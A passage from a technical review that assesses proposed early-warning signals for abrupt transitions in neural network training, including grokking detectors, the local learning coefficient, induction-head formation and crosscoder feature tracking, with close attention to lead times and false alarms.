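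When the alarm goes off, a developer doesn't know *t* and can't determine it from the formula. For an alarm at step 1,500, the formula has two solutions for *t*, about 4,700 and 29,000, and for an alarm at step 3,000 it has none. Two of Xu's runs with the same learning rate set off the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

The lead time also depends on how grokking is defined. Xu requires 98 percent test accuracy for three evaluations in a row. In one Dyck run with a high learning rate, accuracy first crossed 98 percent at step 900 but kept dropping back, and it didn't meet Xu's requirement until step 11,900. The alarm came at step 900, so the lead time was 11,000 steps by Xu's definition but zero if grokking is dated from the first crossing.

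Xu reports no false positives among six control runs trained without weight decay, but this means only that none of the controls grokked. Xu does not count how many set off the alarm. In the modular-arithmetic controls, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold, well past the alarm's tenfold threshold.

Interventions give better evidence that the defect is related to grokking. Xu found the few directions along which a network's weights moved in a normal run, then retrained it while suppressing the part of each gradient that lay outside those directions. This delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. Disturbances meant to raise the defect sped up grokking on Dyck but made no difference in modular arithmetic. On SCAN, mild noise helped, but a single large disturbance stopped the network from grokking within the time allowed. Even if the defect contributes to grokking, it may be useless for predicting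 when grokking will happen.

Xu's other candidate was the share of the weights' movement that lies along a single direction. It began to fall before grokking on Dyck and modular arithmetic, but rose throughout training on SCAN. Someone who had tested only the first two tasks would have mistaken the fall for a general warning sign of grokking.

### Separation between classes

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) examines the network's internal vectors for held-out examples. If the network has learned addition modulo 97, pairs of numbers whose sums have the same remainder form a class and should produce similar vectors, while different classes should produce different ones. The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) divides the average squared distance between class centres by the average squared distance of examples from their own class centre. Golwala measures a baseline at step 3,000 and raises a flag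 when the ratio reaches 2.5 times that value. He chose this threshold in a preliminary sweep on one seed and then kept it fixed.

On multiplication modulo 97, the flag came before grokking in all eight seeds, by 950 steps on average with a standard deviation of 250. Weight norm lagged by 450 steps. A third signal, based on a running average of the gradient, led by about 2,000 steps in some seeds and lagged by up to 6,500 in others. The longest lead was 14,800 steps, or 73 percent of the time to grokking, on the task of combining permutations of five objects. That result came from a single run, in which weight norm also led by 12,600 steps.

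These lead times are measured to the point where held-out accuracy reaches 95 percent, but accuracy starts to rise well before that. In a separate test, Golwala measured accuracy 200 steps after the flag and found it already above 30 percent in four of five seeds. ILDR needs labelled held-out examples, so anyone who can compute it can also compute held-out accuracy. An alarm set at, say, 20 percent accuracy might have given about as much warning, but Golwala did not make that comparison.

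The lead disappeared when the network had more training data. With 40 percent of the table, the flag came 500 steps after grokking, and with 50 percent it came at the same time. Golwala attributes this to the vectors reorganising at almost the same time as the network generalises when data are plentiful. The alarm rule may also be responsible, because it takes its baseline at step 3,000 and these networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100.

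Golwala also changed the training settings when the flag appeared. Cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed grokking from about step 5,600 to step 16,300 on average. With the learning rate cut to a tenth, two of three networks had not grokked by step 20,000. Golwala takes this to suggest that ILDR tracks a condition for generalisation. But cutting either setting at other times would probably delay grokking too, and without a comparison at random times, the experiment can't show that the timing of the flag matters.

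### Signals that arrive with the change

*Less is More* (2025) measures local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a network's vectors spread out around a given point. It estimates this dimension, *d*, from the ratio of each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. The ratio exceeds *μ* with probability *μ*⁻ᵈ, so large ratios are rarer in higher dimensions. For example, the ratio exceeds 2 half the time on a line, but only about once in a thousand cases in ten dimensions.

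The experiment trained small transformers on addition modulo 197, with seven amounts of training data and five seeds for each. The average dimension rose during the first few thousand steps. It then dropped in the networks that grokked and stayed mostly flat in those trained on 10 or 15 percent of the addition table, which did not generalise within 60,000 steps. The drop began when validation accuracy began to rise, not before, although the paper describes it as predicting grokking. Measuring the dimension requires only the training examples, so it could detect generalisation where no labelled held-out data exist.

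The rank of the weight matrices changes even later. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) tracked the effective rank, roughly the number of directions a matrix uses. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. All 29 networks that grokked had fitted their training data by step 250, and they reached 95 percent test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached that accuracy, whether it grokked early or late.

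On average, the fall in rank began about 1,900 steps before the networks reached 95 percent accuracy, but test accuracy had already passed 10 percent in 28 of the 29 networks when the fall began. Mehendale and Chopra also trained networks whose matrices were limited to a low rank from the start, and compared them with networks whose matrices had the same factorised form but no limit on rank. The limits did not reliably speed up grokking, and several prevented it in most or all runs. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that falling rank is a consequence of grokking, not a cause.

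### Alarms in networks that never grok

Mehendale and Chopra also counted false alarms, which most of the other studies did not. They tested a measure of how close each unit's weights are to a single wave, which should suit modular addition especially well because networks learn to solve it with waves. To compute it, they split each unit's weights into frequencies, scaled the magnitudes so that their squares added up to 1, and summed the fourth powers. A pure wave divides its squared magnitude equally between a frequency and its mirror image, so it scores (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2. Weights without structure score about 0.02 to 0.03.

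An alarm went off when a measure rose three standard deviations above its average over a baseline window at the start of training. The negative runs were five networks with one hidden layer, trained on shuffled answers so that there was no rule to learn, and seven transformers that had memorised their training data but not generalised.

| Network and measure | Baseline window (steps) | Grokking runs with an early alarm | Negative runs with an alarm | Median lead (steps) |
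|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, wave measure | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 |
| Simple network, wave measure | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| Simple network, wave measure | 10,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Simple network, size of gradient | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 |
| Simple network, size of gradient | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Simple network, size of gradient | 10,000 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
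| Transformer, wave measure | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 7,625 |
| Transformer, wave measure | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |

The wave measure would look excellent without the column for negative runs. In the simple networks, its alarm went off at or just after the end of the baseline window, whichever window the researchers chose, so lengthening the window from 2,500 to 5,000 steps shortened its lead time by 2,500 steps.

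The seven transformers are less certain negatives than the networks with shuffled answers, because some might have grokked with more training. Six had weaker weight decay than the main runs, and all seven stopped at step 25,000, when three had reached 9 to 13 percent test accuracy. The five networks with shuffled answers had no rule to find, and the wave measure gave a false alarm in all of them.

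Of 63 combinations of measure, window and threshold tested on the simple networks, only one gave an early alarm in every grokking run and no alarms in the negative runs. It used the size of the gradient with a window of 5,000 steps. With a window of 2,500 steps, the same measure gave a false alarm in all five negative runs. A developer would have had no reason to prefer 5,000 steps beforehand, and one combination out of 63 may succeed by luck. Five negative runs are also too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. Mehendale and Chopra call the result exploratory.

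In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) chose 100 training examples and recorded, at each step, how much probability the network gave to each correct answer. They summarised the spread of these values with 19 numbers and fitted a linear rule for how those numbers change over a short window of training. The signal is the fit's error, which grows when the network's outputs change in a way the rule can't reproduce. An alarm requires an error above ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. They fixed this alarm criterion before testing it on new seeds.

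The test used two-layer transformers learning modular addition, of which 5 grokked and 12 did not. In about 93 percent of pairings of a grokking run with a non-grokking run, the grokking run had the higher alarm score. But the alarm went off in 4 of the 5 grokking runs and in 6 of the 12 others. So 40 percent of the runs that set off the alarm grokked, compared with 29 percent of all runs.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more grokking runs. At five times the baseline, without requiring a second window, the rule caught all five grokking runs but also went off in 11 of the 12 others. At 20 times, it went off in only 3 of the 12 but caught two of the five. On another set of seeds, the original rule caught none of the grokking runs. Wang and colleagues report these results and recommend the signal only for finding stretches of training that deserve a closer look.

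Wang and colleagues also compared the new signal with the weight norm. When they scored each run by the highest value each measure reached, the weight norm separated grokking from non-grokking runs almost perfectly, while the new signal did worse than chance. They then used one set of seeds to set thresholds that gave both measures a false-alarm rate of 50 percent. On the test runs, the weight norm produced no alarms, while the new signal detected three quarters of the grokking runs with a median lead of about 270 steps. A measure that separates finished runs well may therefore fail to predict grokking while a run is in progress.

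One of their experiments comes close to directly testing the idea behind critical slowing down. They added the same amount of random noise to networks at different points in training. Over the following steps, networks with a high fitting error strayed about three times as far from their course as networks with a low one. This suggests that networks are more fragile near the transition, but the experiment compared only four runs with five at each noise level and did not measure how quickly the networks recovered.

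### From an early alarm to a date

Even an alarm that always comes early may not tell a developer when to act, because the lead time can vary widely. Wang and colleagues' four correct alarms had a median lead of 1,068 steps, with a 95 percent interval of 142 to 2,426. Golwala states that the ILDR flag does not predict how long generalisation will take. In the test with five seeds, accuracy 200 steps after the flag ranged from 7 to 99 percent.

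*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* tries to estimate the remaining time. Its measure, spectral entropy *H*, is high when a representation spreads evenly over many directions and low when a few dominate. The networks grok after the entropy falls to a critical value *H**, and the paper fits the wait as

Δ*T* = *C*(*H* − *H**)^1.65.

Halving the gap to the critical value thus cuts the predicted wait to about a third. Unlike Xu's formula, this one uses a quantity that is measurable before the network groks, so a developer can use it to predict the wait if *H** and *C* carry over from earlier runs.

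The fit explains 54 percent of the variance in the time remaining before grokking. Its 1,428 measurements come from only ten networks, all of which grokked, so it doesn't show what the formula would predict for a network that never groks. The paper reports a mean advance warning of about 12,000 steps, or roughly half of the training budget, counted from when the forecast first came within 20 percent of the true remaining time. A developer can't identify that moment until the network has grokked, and a poor forecast may come that close by chance.

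The paper describes the exponent as consistent with critical slowing down. But an exponent above 1 means the gap closes faster and faster as grokking approaches. The formula also does not describe how the network recovers from disturbances, and it is this recovery that slows down in the physical theory.

A forecast of when a network will grok should also be more accurate than a guess based on the average of earlier runs. In Wang and colleagues' main set of runs, networks with the same weight decay grokked at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361 steps. Someone who had trained a few such networks could have predicted the next one's grokking step fairly well from their average alone. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the standard deviation was about 4,100 steps, so a signal could improve on the average by much more. Comparing forecasts with this baseline takes many runs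 under the same settings. Howe's grokking benchmark has 466 runs, many more than any of the samples here.

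## Learning stages in language models and the local learning coefficient

Language models mostly train on text they haven't seen before, unlike networks that grok, which see the same few thousand examples repeatedly. Language models therefore rarely go through a long period in which they have memorised their training data but learned nothing general. Some of their abilities still appear abruptly. The best-studied case is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Induction heads are not a world model, because they track patterns in the text rather than the things the text describes. But researchers know how they work and roughly when they form, so they are a good test for methods of detecting transitions.

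One such method uses the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes the geometry of the loss around the network's current parameters. The LLC is attractive for early warning because a developer can estimate it without knowing which circuit will form or having a test for the ability.

### Two attention heads and a bump in the loss

Suppose a model is reading a story about Mr Dursley and splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The name has appeared once, and the model has just read "D" for the second time. Two heads in different layers let it predict "urs":

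1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the residual stream of the next one. The stream at the first "urs" now records that the token before it was "D".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "D" searches for a position with a record of "D". It finds the first "urs" and raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

The model uses the same two steps to predict "ley" after "urs". The steps would work just as well for an invented name, because they rely on the text in the model's context rather than on names it learned in training.

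In 2022 Olsson and colleagues followed these heads through training. According to Barez and colleagues, the heads in their models formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gained from context by subtracting its loss at the 50th token of a passage from its loss at the 500th. This difference changed abruptly in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump.

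The bump is of little use as a warning because it appears only once the heads are already forming, and most transitions are too small to produce one. If a new ability lowers the loss by 2 on one token in a thousand, the average loss falls by only 0.002, which is easy to miss in the noise. The network can therefore change internally even when the loss curve looks smooth.

Olsson and colleagues also tested whether the circuit causes the ability or only appears at the same time. They changed the architecture so that attention automatically mixed in information about the previous token, which let the whole circuit fit in one layer. One-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. This is stronger evidence than removing the heads from a finished model, which shows only that it depends on them.

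The individual heads may change less abruptly than the model's behaviour. In controlled settings, Aaditya Singh and colleagues found in 2024 that many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour and that their contributions roughly added up. The sharp change came from their combined effect. Measuring each head could therefore reveal a change before the model's predictions shifted, but researchers would have to know what kind of head to look for.

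### Grammar before grammatical judgement

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Angelica Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes another transition, in masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. During a sharp drop in the loss, some attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Accuracy on a grammar benchmark improved afterwards. When the researchers suppressed this attention pattern, the improvement came later.

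The structure is thus a plausible precursor of the grammatical ability. Even the ordinary loss curve dropped before the benchmark score improved, which is more encouraging than the bump for induction heads. But a developer who saw the drop would not have known that grammar was about to improve, because researchers worked out the connection afterwards.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that two more general measurements, both of model complexity, also spiked when the grammatical structure emerged. They propose the LLC as a complexity measure with a firmer theoretical basis.

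### What the coefficient measures

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are models of this kind. Let *w*\* be the current parameters, and suppose they sit at a local minimum of the loss. Now collect all nearby settings whose loss is at most *ε* higher, and call their volume *V*(*ε*). As *ε* shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks as

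*V*(*ε*) ≈ *cε*^*λ* (log 1/*ε*)^(*m*−1).

The exponent *λ* is the LLC, *c* is a constant, and *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity. In the simplest cases *m* is 1 and the logarithm disappears.

With one parameter, the volume is a width. If the loss is *w*², the values of *w* with loss at most *ε* lie between −√*ε* and √*ε*, so the width is 2*ε*^(1/2) and *λ* = 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the width is 2*ε*^(1/4) and *λ* = 1/4.

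| Permitted extra loss *ε* | Width for loss *w*² | Width for loss *w*⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each time the permitted loss falls by a factor of 100, the width falls by a factor of 10 in the *w*² valley but only by about 3.2 in the *w*⁴ valley. The *w*⁴ valley is wider near its bottom, which is what researchers mean by "more degenerate".

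The LLC differs from sharpness, though the two are easy to confuse. A loss of 100*w*² gives a valley ten times narrower than *w*², but its width shrinks at the same rate, so the extra steepness changes only *c* and *λ* is still 1/2.

When several parameters affect the loss independently, their contributions to *λ* add up. The loss *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ has *λ* = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and a parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing. The loss (*u* + *v*)² has two parameters but *λ* = 1/2, because raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The logarithm appears when valleys cross, as in the loss *u*²*v*², which is zero along both axes and has *λ* = 1/2 and *m* = 2.

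If the data determine each of a model's *d* parameters separately, *λ* equals *d*/2. A lower value means the model has fewer effective constraints, so one can read the LLC as half the number of parameter directions that affect the loss, adjusted for how steeply the loss rises along them.

### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues found a way to estimate the LLC by sampling nearby parameters:

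*λ̂* = *nβ*(E[*ℓ*ₙ(*w*)] − *ℓ*ₙ(*w*\*)).

Here *ℓ*ₙ is the average loss on *n* examples, *β* is a setting called the inverse temperature, and E is an average over the sampled parameters. A program samples the parameters by starting at *w*\* and taking many small steps, recording the loss as it goes. Each step combines a move downhill on a batch of data, a pull back towards *w*\*, and random noise. If the region around *w*\* is degenerate, the noise can move the parameters far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

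The one-parameter cases show why the formula works. With a loss of *w*² and no pull, the sampled values follow a bell curve proportional to exp(−*nβw*²), with variance 1/(2*nβ*). The average extra loss is therefore 1/(2*nβ*), and multiplying by *nβ* gives 1/2. With a loss of *w*⁴, the average extra loss is 1/(4*nβ*), and the same multiplication gives 1/4.

The pull complicates this. For a bowl-shaped loss, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, write out how much each direction adds to the estimate. If the loss has curvature *μ* in some direction and the pull has strength *γ*, the contribution is

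½ · *nβμ* / (*nβμ* + *γ*).

The amount a direction adds to the estimate approaches 1/2 only if the data constrain the parameter much more strongly than the pull does. The direction adds 1/4 if the two are equally strong, and less than 0.05 if the data's constraint is a tenth as strong as the pull. The estimate therefore depends on curvature, unlike the true LLC.

This may explain some results from models whose LLC is known. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree *d*, which should have an LLC of about *d*/2, and got lower estimates. The more likely explanation is that high powers of *x* are close to zero on the short interval the inputs came from, so the data barely constrain their coefficients and the sampler only partly counts them. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different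 polynomials can behave identically on a short interval, but two different polynomials can't agree everywhere on an interval. The highest-degree polynomials also had more coefficients than the 500 data points could fix. For a linear network of limited rank *r*, the theoretical LLC is −0.5*r*² + 100*r*, and the estimates followed −0.429*r*² + 87.3*r*. The form is correct, but both coefficients are 13 or 14 percent too small. Differences between checkpoints measured with the same settings are therefore more trustworthy than the values themselves.

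### Why the preferred solution can switch suddenly

Singular learning theory also gives a reason to expect abrupt transitions. In Bayesian inference, a model doesn't settle on one set of parameters. It spreads probability over all of them and shifts it as data arrive. The probability of a whole region of parameters depends on its free energy, which is approximately

*F* = *nℓ* + *λ* log *n*,

where *ℓ* is the loss at the best point in the region, *λ* is the LLC there and *n* is the number of data samples. Lower free energy means more probability. The formula trades accuracy against complexity, and since *n* grows faster than log *n*, accuracy counts for more as data accumulate.

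If a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but an LLC 5 higher, it becomes the preferred solution once 0.01*n* exceeds 5 log *n*.

| Samples *n* | Advantage from lower loss, 0.01*n* | Cost of higher LLC, 5 log *n* | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | Simple |
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 40.0 | Simple |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | About equal |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | Complex |
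| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | Complex |

The switch is sharp because probability depends exponentially on free energy. If we ignore the smaller terms in the formula, the odds are about 23,000 to 1 in favor of the simple solution at 3,000 samples and about 1,700 to 1 against it at 5,000. This is a first-order transition, in which one solution becomes more probable than another although neither has changed.

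The figure of 4,170 is a number of samples (*n*) in Bayesian inference, not a training step. Bayesian inference weighs every possible parameter setting at once. An optimiser has only one setting at a time and must travel from one valley to the other, which may happen long after the other valley has become preferable, or never. Hoogland and colleagues therefore use the theory as an analogy, and say that its connection to stages in ordinary training remains to be understood.

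### Five stages in a small language model

To test whether the LLC detects real changes, Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Two attention layers are enough for an induction circuit. The researchers estimated the LLC at many checkpoints and treated plateaus in the curve as boundaries between stages. Then they looked for changes in the model during each stage.

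| Stage | Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | It learned which token usually follows the current one |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | It began to use the positions of tokens and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model gained more from context |
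| LM5 | After 17,000 | The researchers found nothing significant |

The match is good for the first four stages. Around the end of LM1, for example, the model's predictions came closest to those of the best predictor that uses only the current token. The LLC fell during LM3, so by this measure the model became simpler while half of the induction circuit was forming. Hoogland and colleagues can't explain the fall, though they suggest it may come from interactions between heads.

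The earliest trace of the circuit appeared in LM2, when the heads that later formed it began to read from and write to the same parts of the residual stream. This happened before any measurable change in what the heads attended to or in the model's output, so it could be a useful precursor. But the researchers knew which pairs of heads to examine because they had already identified the finished circuit. Nanda and colleagues faced the same difficulty with modular addition.

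A second network, with about 50,000 parameters, learned linear regression from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contained input-output pairs produced by a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the network had to predict the output for a new input. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to ignore the examples and predict close to zero, which is the best guess without knowing the rule. From then until step 40,000, it learned to use the examples.

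From there until step 320,000, its LLC fell over two further stages. The network kept improving on typical prompts but became worse at using examples with unusually large inputs, as many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. This is the study's best argument for the LLC as a monitor, because performance on ordinary data only improved, while the falling LLC was a sign of another change. The LLC did not identify that change, and the researchers had to find the loss of robustness by testing for it. They found no significant change in the fifth and last stage.

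In this network, two of the four boundaries were also visible in the loss curve. Curvature measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, revealed only one of the four. Curvature and the LLC rose together in the first part of the second stage, but from about step 20,000 curvature fell while the LLC kept rising.

In repeat runs with five different seeds, the regression network went through the same five stages each time, with little variation. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, but in three of them the last stage split into further ones. Hoogland and colleagues note that the estimates are noisy late in training and draw no conclusions from these extra stages.

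### Grokking and toy models of superposition

In grokking, the network's training loss is close to zero both before and after it generalises. If the memorising and general solutions fit the training data equally well, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC at any number of samples. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use the theory to identify the preferred solution and experiments to study when the network generalises.

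In small networks trained on addition modulo 53, with results averaged over 100 seeds, the LLC rose to a peak while training accuracy stayed at its maximum, then fell as validation accuracy climbed. Because the peak came before the networks generalised and the estimate used only training data, the LLC could be useful where no labelled held-out examples exist.

The LLC may not have been necessary for this. The trace of the Hessian, a simpler measure of average curvature, would have timed the onset of grokking about as well, because it followed almost the same course until the networks had generalised. After that, the LLC fell further and the trace rose.

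An averaged curve also doesn't show how much advance warning was possible in each run, and a peak, like the energy minimum in Park and colleagues' study, can be recognised only afterwards. Cullen and colleagues' comparison doesn't include networks that never grok, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. A fixed threshold wouldn't carry over from one network to another either, because the final LLC rose in proportion to the width of the hidden layer, even though networks of every width they tested eventually generalised.

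Their mathematics supports this account less directly than their experiment does. For a network with *K* hidden units, they derive an LLC of at most *pK*/2 for the memorising solution and *K*(3*p* − 1)/2 for a typical general one. With *p* = 53 and *K* = 1,024, as in the main experiment, these are 27,136 and 80,896. Taken at face value, the general solution would be more complex and the LLC should rise, but the researchers measured a fall. The formulas aren't strictly comparable, because the first treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. The second also gives too high a value if the trained network effectively uses only some of its hidden units.

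Lakkapragada proposed that the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the change in its free energy, much as the rate of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on an energy difference. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Their grokking times varied with free energy in the expected direction, but the fit explained little of the variation.

Even if the formula had fit well, it could not have forecast grokking, because it uses the network's free energy after grokking. Lakkapragada computed the before-and-after LLCs only for runs that grokked, and so missed a rare chance to look for false alarms in the other 332 runs.

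The other common test bed is a very small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It stores its features in superposition, as the taxi network did with its intersections, and during training it moves abruptly from one arrangement of the features to another. When the features are plotted as points, they form a polygon that gains corners during training. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found that both Bayesian inference and ordinary training produced such jumps in these networks, and that the estimated LLC changed suddenly when the jumps occurred. This is some of the best evidence that the theory is relevant to ordinary training.

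Lakkapragada's waiting-time formula did not hold in these networks. Across 60 of them, the relationship between free energy and time sloped in the opposite direction from the grokking result. The slope changed sign again with a cruder method of finding transitions that did not smooth the loss curve. Lakkapragada judged the experiment inconclusive. The reversal is a reason for caution about stage-finding in general, because a choice as minor as whether to smooth a curve decided the direction of the result.

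### Estimates on larger models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC at checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, a thousand times larger than the models in earlier work. Nobody knows the true LLC of such a large model, so they looked for an independent check on their estimates. If the data constrain few directions in a model's parameter space, it should be possible to store the parameters less precisely without raising the loss much.

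In experiments with several compression methods, including rounding the parameters to fewer bits, models with higher LLCs were generally harder to compress. For rounding, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. This suggests that the estimates measure something real at that scale, but it doesn't show that the LLC marks when particular abilities appear.

Ji and colleagues tested that connection more directly in Pythia-1B. They studied bracket matching, where after "( [" the model should close the square bracket first. By switching off parts of the model and editing their outputs, they identified a five-stage circuit. They then measured the geometry around each of the model's 144 components (attention heads and other main blocks) at all 154 public checkpoints.

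They found that, with the usual pull towards the trained parameters, the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. The estimate then describes a region where the model behaves differently from the one under study. But a pull strong enough to prevent this swamped the influence of the data. Ji and colleagues instead restricted the samples to a region where the predictions stayed the same. Earlier estimates on large models did not have this restriction.

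When a component's total curvature changed between two checkpoints, the effect of removing that component tended to change too (median rank correlation 0.51). But most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the local learning coefficient (LLC), distinguished the components better, but it did not track the growth of a component that was already part of the circuit. This is a serious gap for a monitor, because a developer would want to know when an existing circuit is getting stronger.

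Pythia-1B also learned to match brackets slowly and only partially, reaching 59.5 percent accuracy, so the study had no abrupt onset to predict.

### Using the coefficient as a warning

Barez and colleagues conclude in their November 2026 review that the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective, and that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance. Ji and colleagues, whose work appeared the same month, don't attempt such a forecast either. Several features of the method help explain the lack of forecasts.

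The first is how researchers find the boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues fit a smooth curve through all the LLC estimates from a run and look for points where its slope is zero or nearly zero. The smoothing uses later checkpoints as well as earlier ones, and a developer doesn't have the later ones mid-run. The result also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much one smooths, and how close to zero the slope has to be. They measured the slope against the logarithm of the training step, which doesn't move true peaks and troughs but can change which flat stretches count as boundaries.

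In their language model, the boundary at step 6,500 came 2,000 steps before the start of the stage in which induction heads formed, so in hindsight it looks like a warning. But the developer would have noticed the turn only after the LLC had fallen some way, and a boundary doesn't indicate what is about to change. The same rule would also have set off an alarm at the step 900 boundary, 7,600 steps before that stage, and at boundaries late in training that were followed by no change anyone could find.

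The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. A sampler that starts there could move to parameters with a lower loss than the starting point, which lowers the estimate and can make it negative. Hoogland and colleagues avoided this with a strong pull toward the starting point and got stable values throughout training, but why the method works away from a minimum is an open problem. Sampler settings that work well at the end of a run can fail earlier in it, so a developer can't rely on tuning them once.

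A large developer could run this analysis on a model with 3 billion parameters by drawing fewer samples and accepting noisier estimates. The full analysis of the 3-million-parameter model took about 200 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Hoogland and colleagues found that the compute required grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the larger model would need about 200,000 hours at the same settings. Their repeat runs used far fewer samples and took only about 2 hours each on Google's TPU chips, which would scale up to about 2,000 hours.

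Measuring the LLC of individual parts of a network, or on selected kinds of data, may give more specific signals. A developer could estimate the LLC only on text about a dangerous subject. George Wang and colleagues used such refined estimates to separate the roles of attention heads in small models, and other researchers have adapted the LLC to the policies of reinforcement-learning agents. But no one has shown that the refined estimates change early or reliably enough to serve as an alarm. Checking this would take a run-by-run test like the one Howe carried out for induction heads.

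### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

A developer who wants to know what is changing, and not just that something is, could track the network's features with a crosscoder. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoders that researchers used on the maze networks. It learns one shared list of features from the activations of several checkpoints, so a researcher can follow each feature as it appears, grows or fades.

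In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to snapshots of language models taken during training. They found that most features began to form around one point in training and that more complex ones emerged later, which they interpret as a shift from learning the statistics of the text to learning features. They also traced connections between the features and the model's performance on other tasks.

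*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared Pythia checkpoints in pairs and groups of three. Early features often responded to specific tokens. Some of these faded, while features that detect grammatical categories, such as nouns derived from verbs, grew stronger. Features kept changing after accuracy levelled off. Unlike in grokking, these changes did not have to be followed by a jump in accuracy, so an alarm triggered by any change in features would produce many false alarms.

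Crosscoders also have a practical drawback. The shared list of features is learned from all the checkpoints together, so it can include a late-forming feature only once the researcher has the late checkpoints. During a run, a developer could train a new crosscoder on each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and look for features that exist only in the newer one. This would detect a feature soon after it formed, which is useful only if the feature forms before the dangerous ability.

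### A jump in Pythia-1.4B

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, use a much simpler summary of the activations. For each document and each layer they compute two numbers. One measures how far the document's average activation lies from that of other documents, relative to the spread within the document. The other is the effective number of directions in which the document's tokens vary. If *C* is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, this second number is

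*d*_C = (tr *C*)² / tr(*C*²),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the tokens vary equally in *k* directions, *d*_C is *k*.

As a document passes through the layers, the pair of numbers traces a path. The paths all ended in the same small region in eight trained models from five families, but moved away from it in most of 156 networks with random parameters. Song and colleagues then computed the paths for 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. Between training steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer states inside the region rose from almost zero to a large majority.

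They call this a phase transition. Another of their measures, which records how far each layer continues the movement of the layer before it, dropped to about zero in the same interval. A third, which shows whether neighbouring paths converge, turned positive without a jump. The evidence comes from a single run with no public checkpoints between the two steps, so the change could have taken 10 steps or 250. Either would be fast in a run of 143,000 steps. The position of the paths can also mislead on its own. At step 0, the untrained network's deep-layer states also lay inside the region, because its paths happened to be passing through.

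The jump is unlikely to be the formation of induction heads, although Song and colleagues mention the two together. Pythia models train on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so steps 256 and 512 correspond to about 0.5 and 1.1 billion tokens. Howe found almost no copying in Pythia at step 512, so the change in the paths seems to come before induction heads form.

That order doesn't make the jump a good warning sign for copying. All eight trained models had reached the region, so the jump may only show that a language model has begun to train properly. In Pythia-1.4B it was over within the first 0.4 percent of training, and it can't be used to distinguish a model that will develop some later ability from one that won't.

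## Forecasting induction heads run by run

Researchers have used two methods to forecast when induction heads will form. One predicts the time from the training settings before the run starts. The other is applied during the run, once a component that the heads depend on has appeared, and estimates how much longer the heads will take to form.

### One date for each configuration

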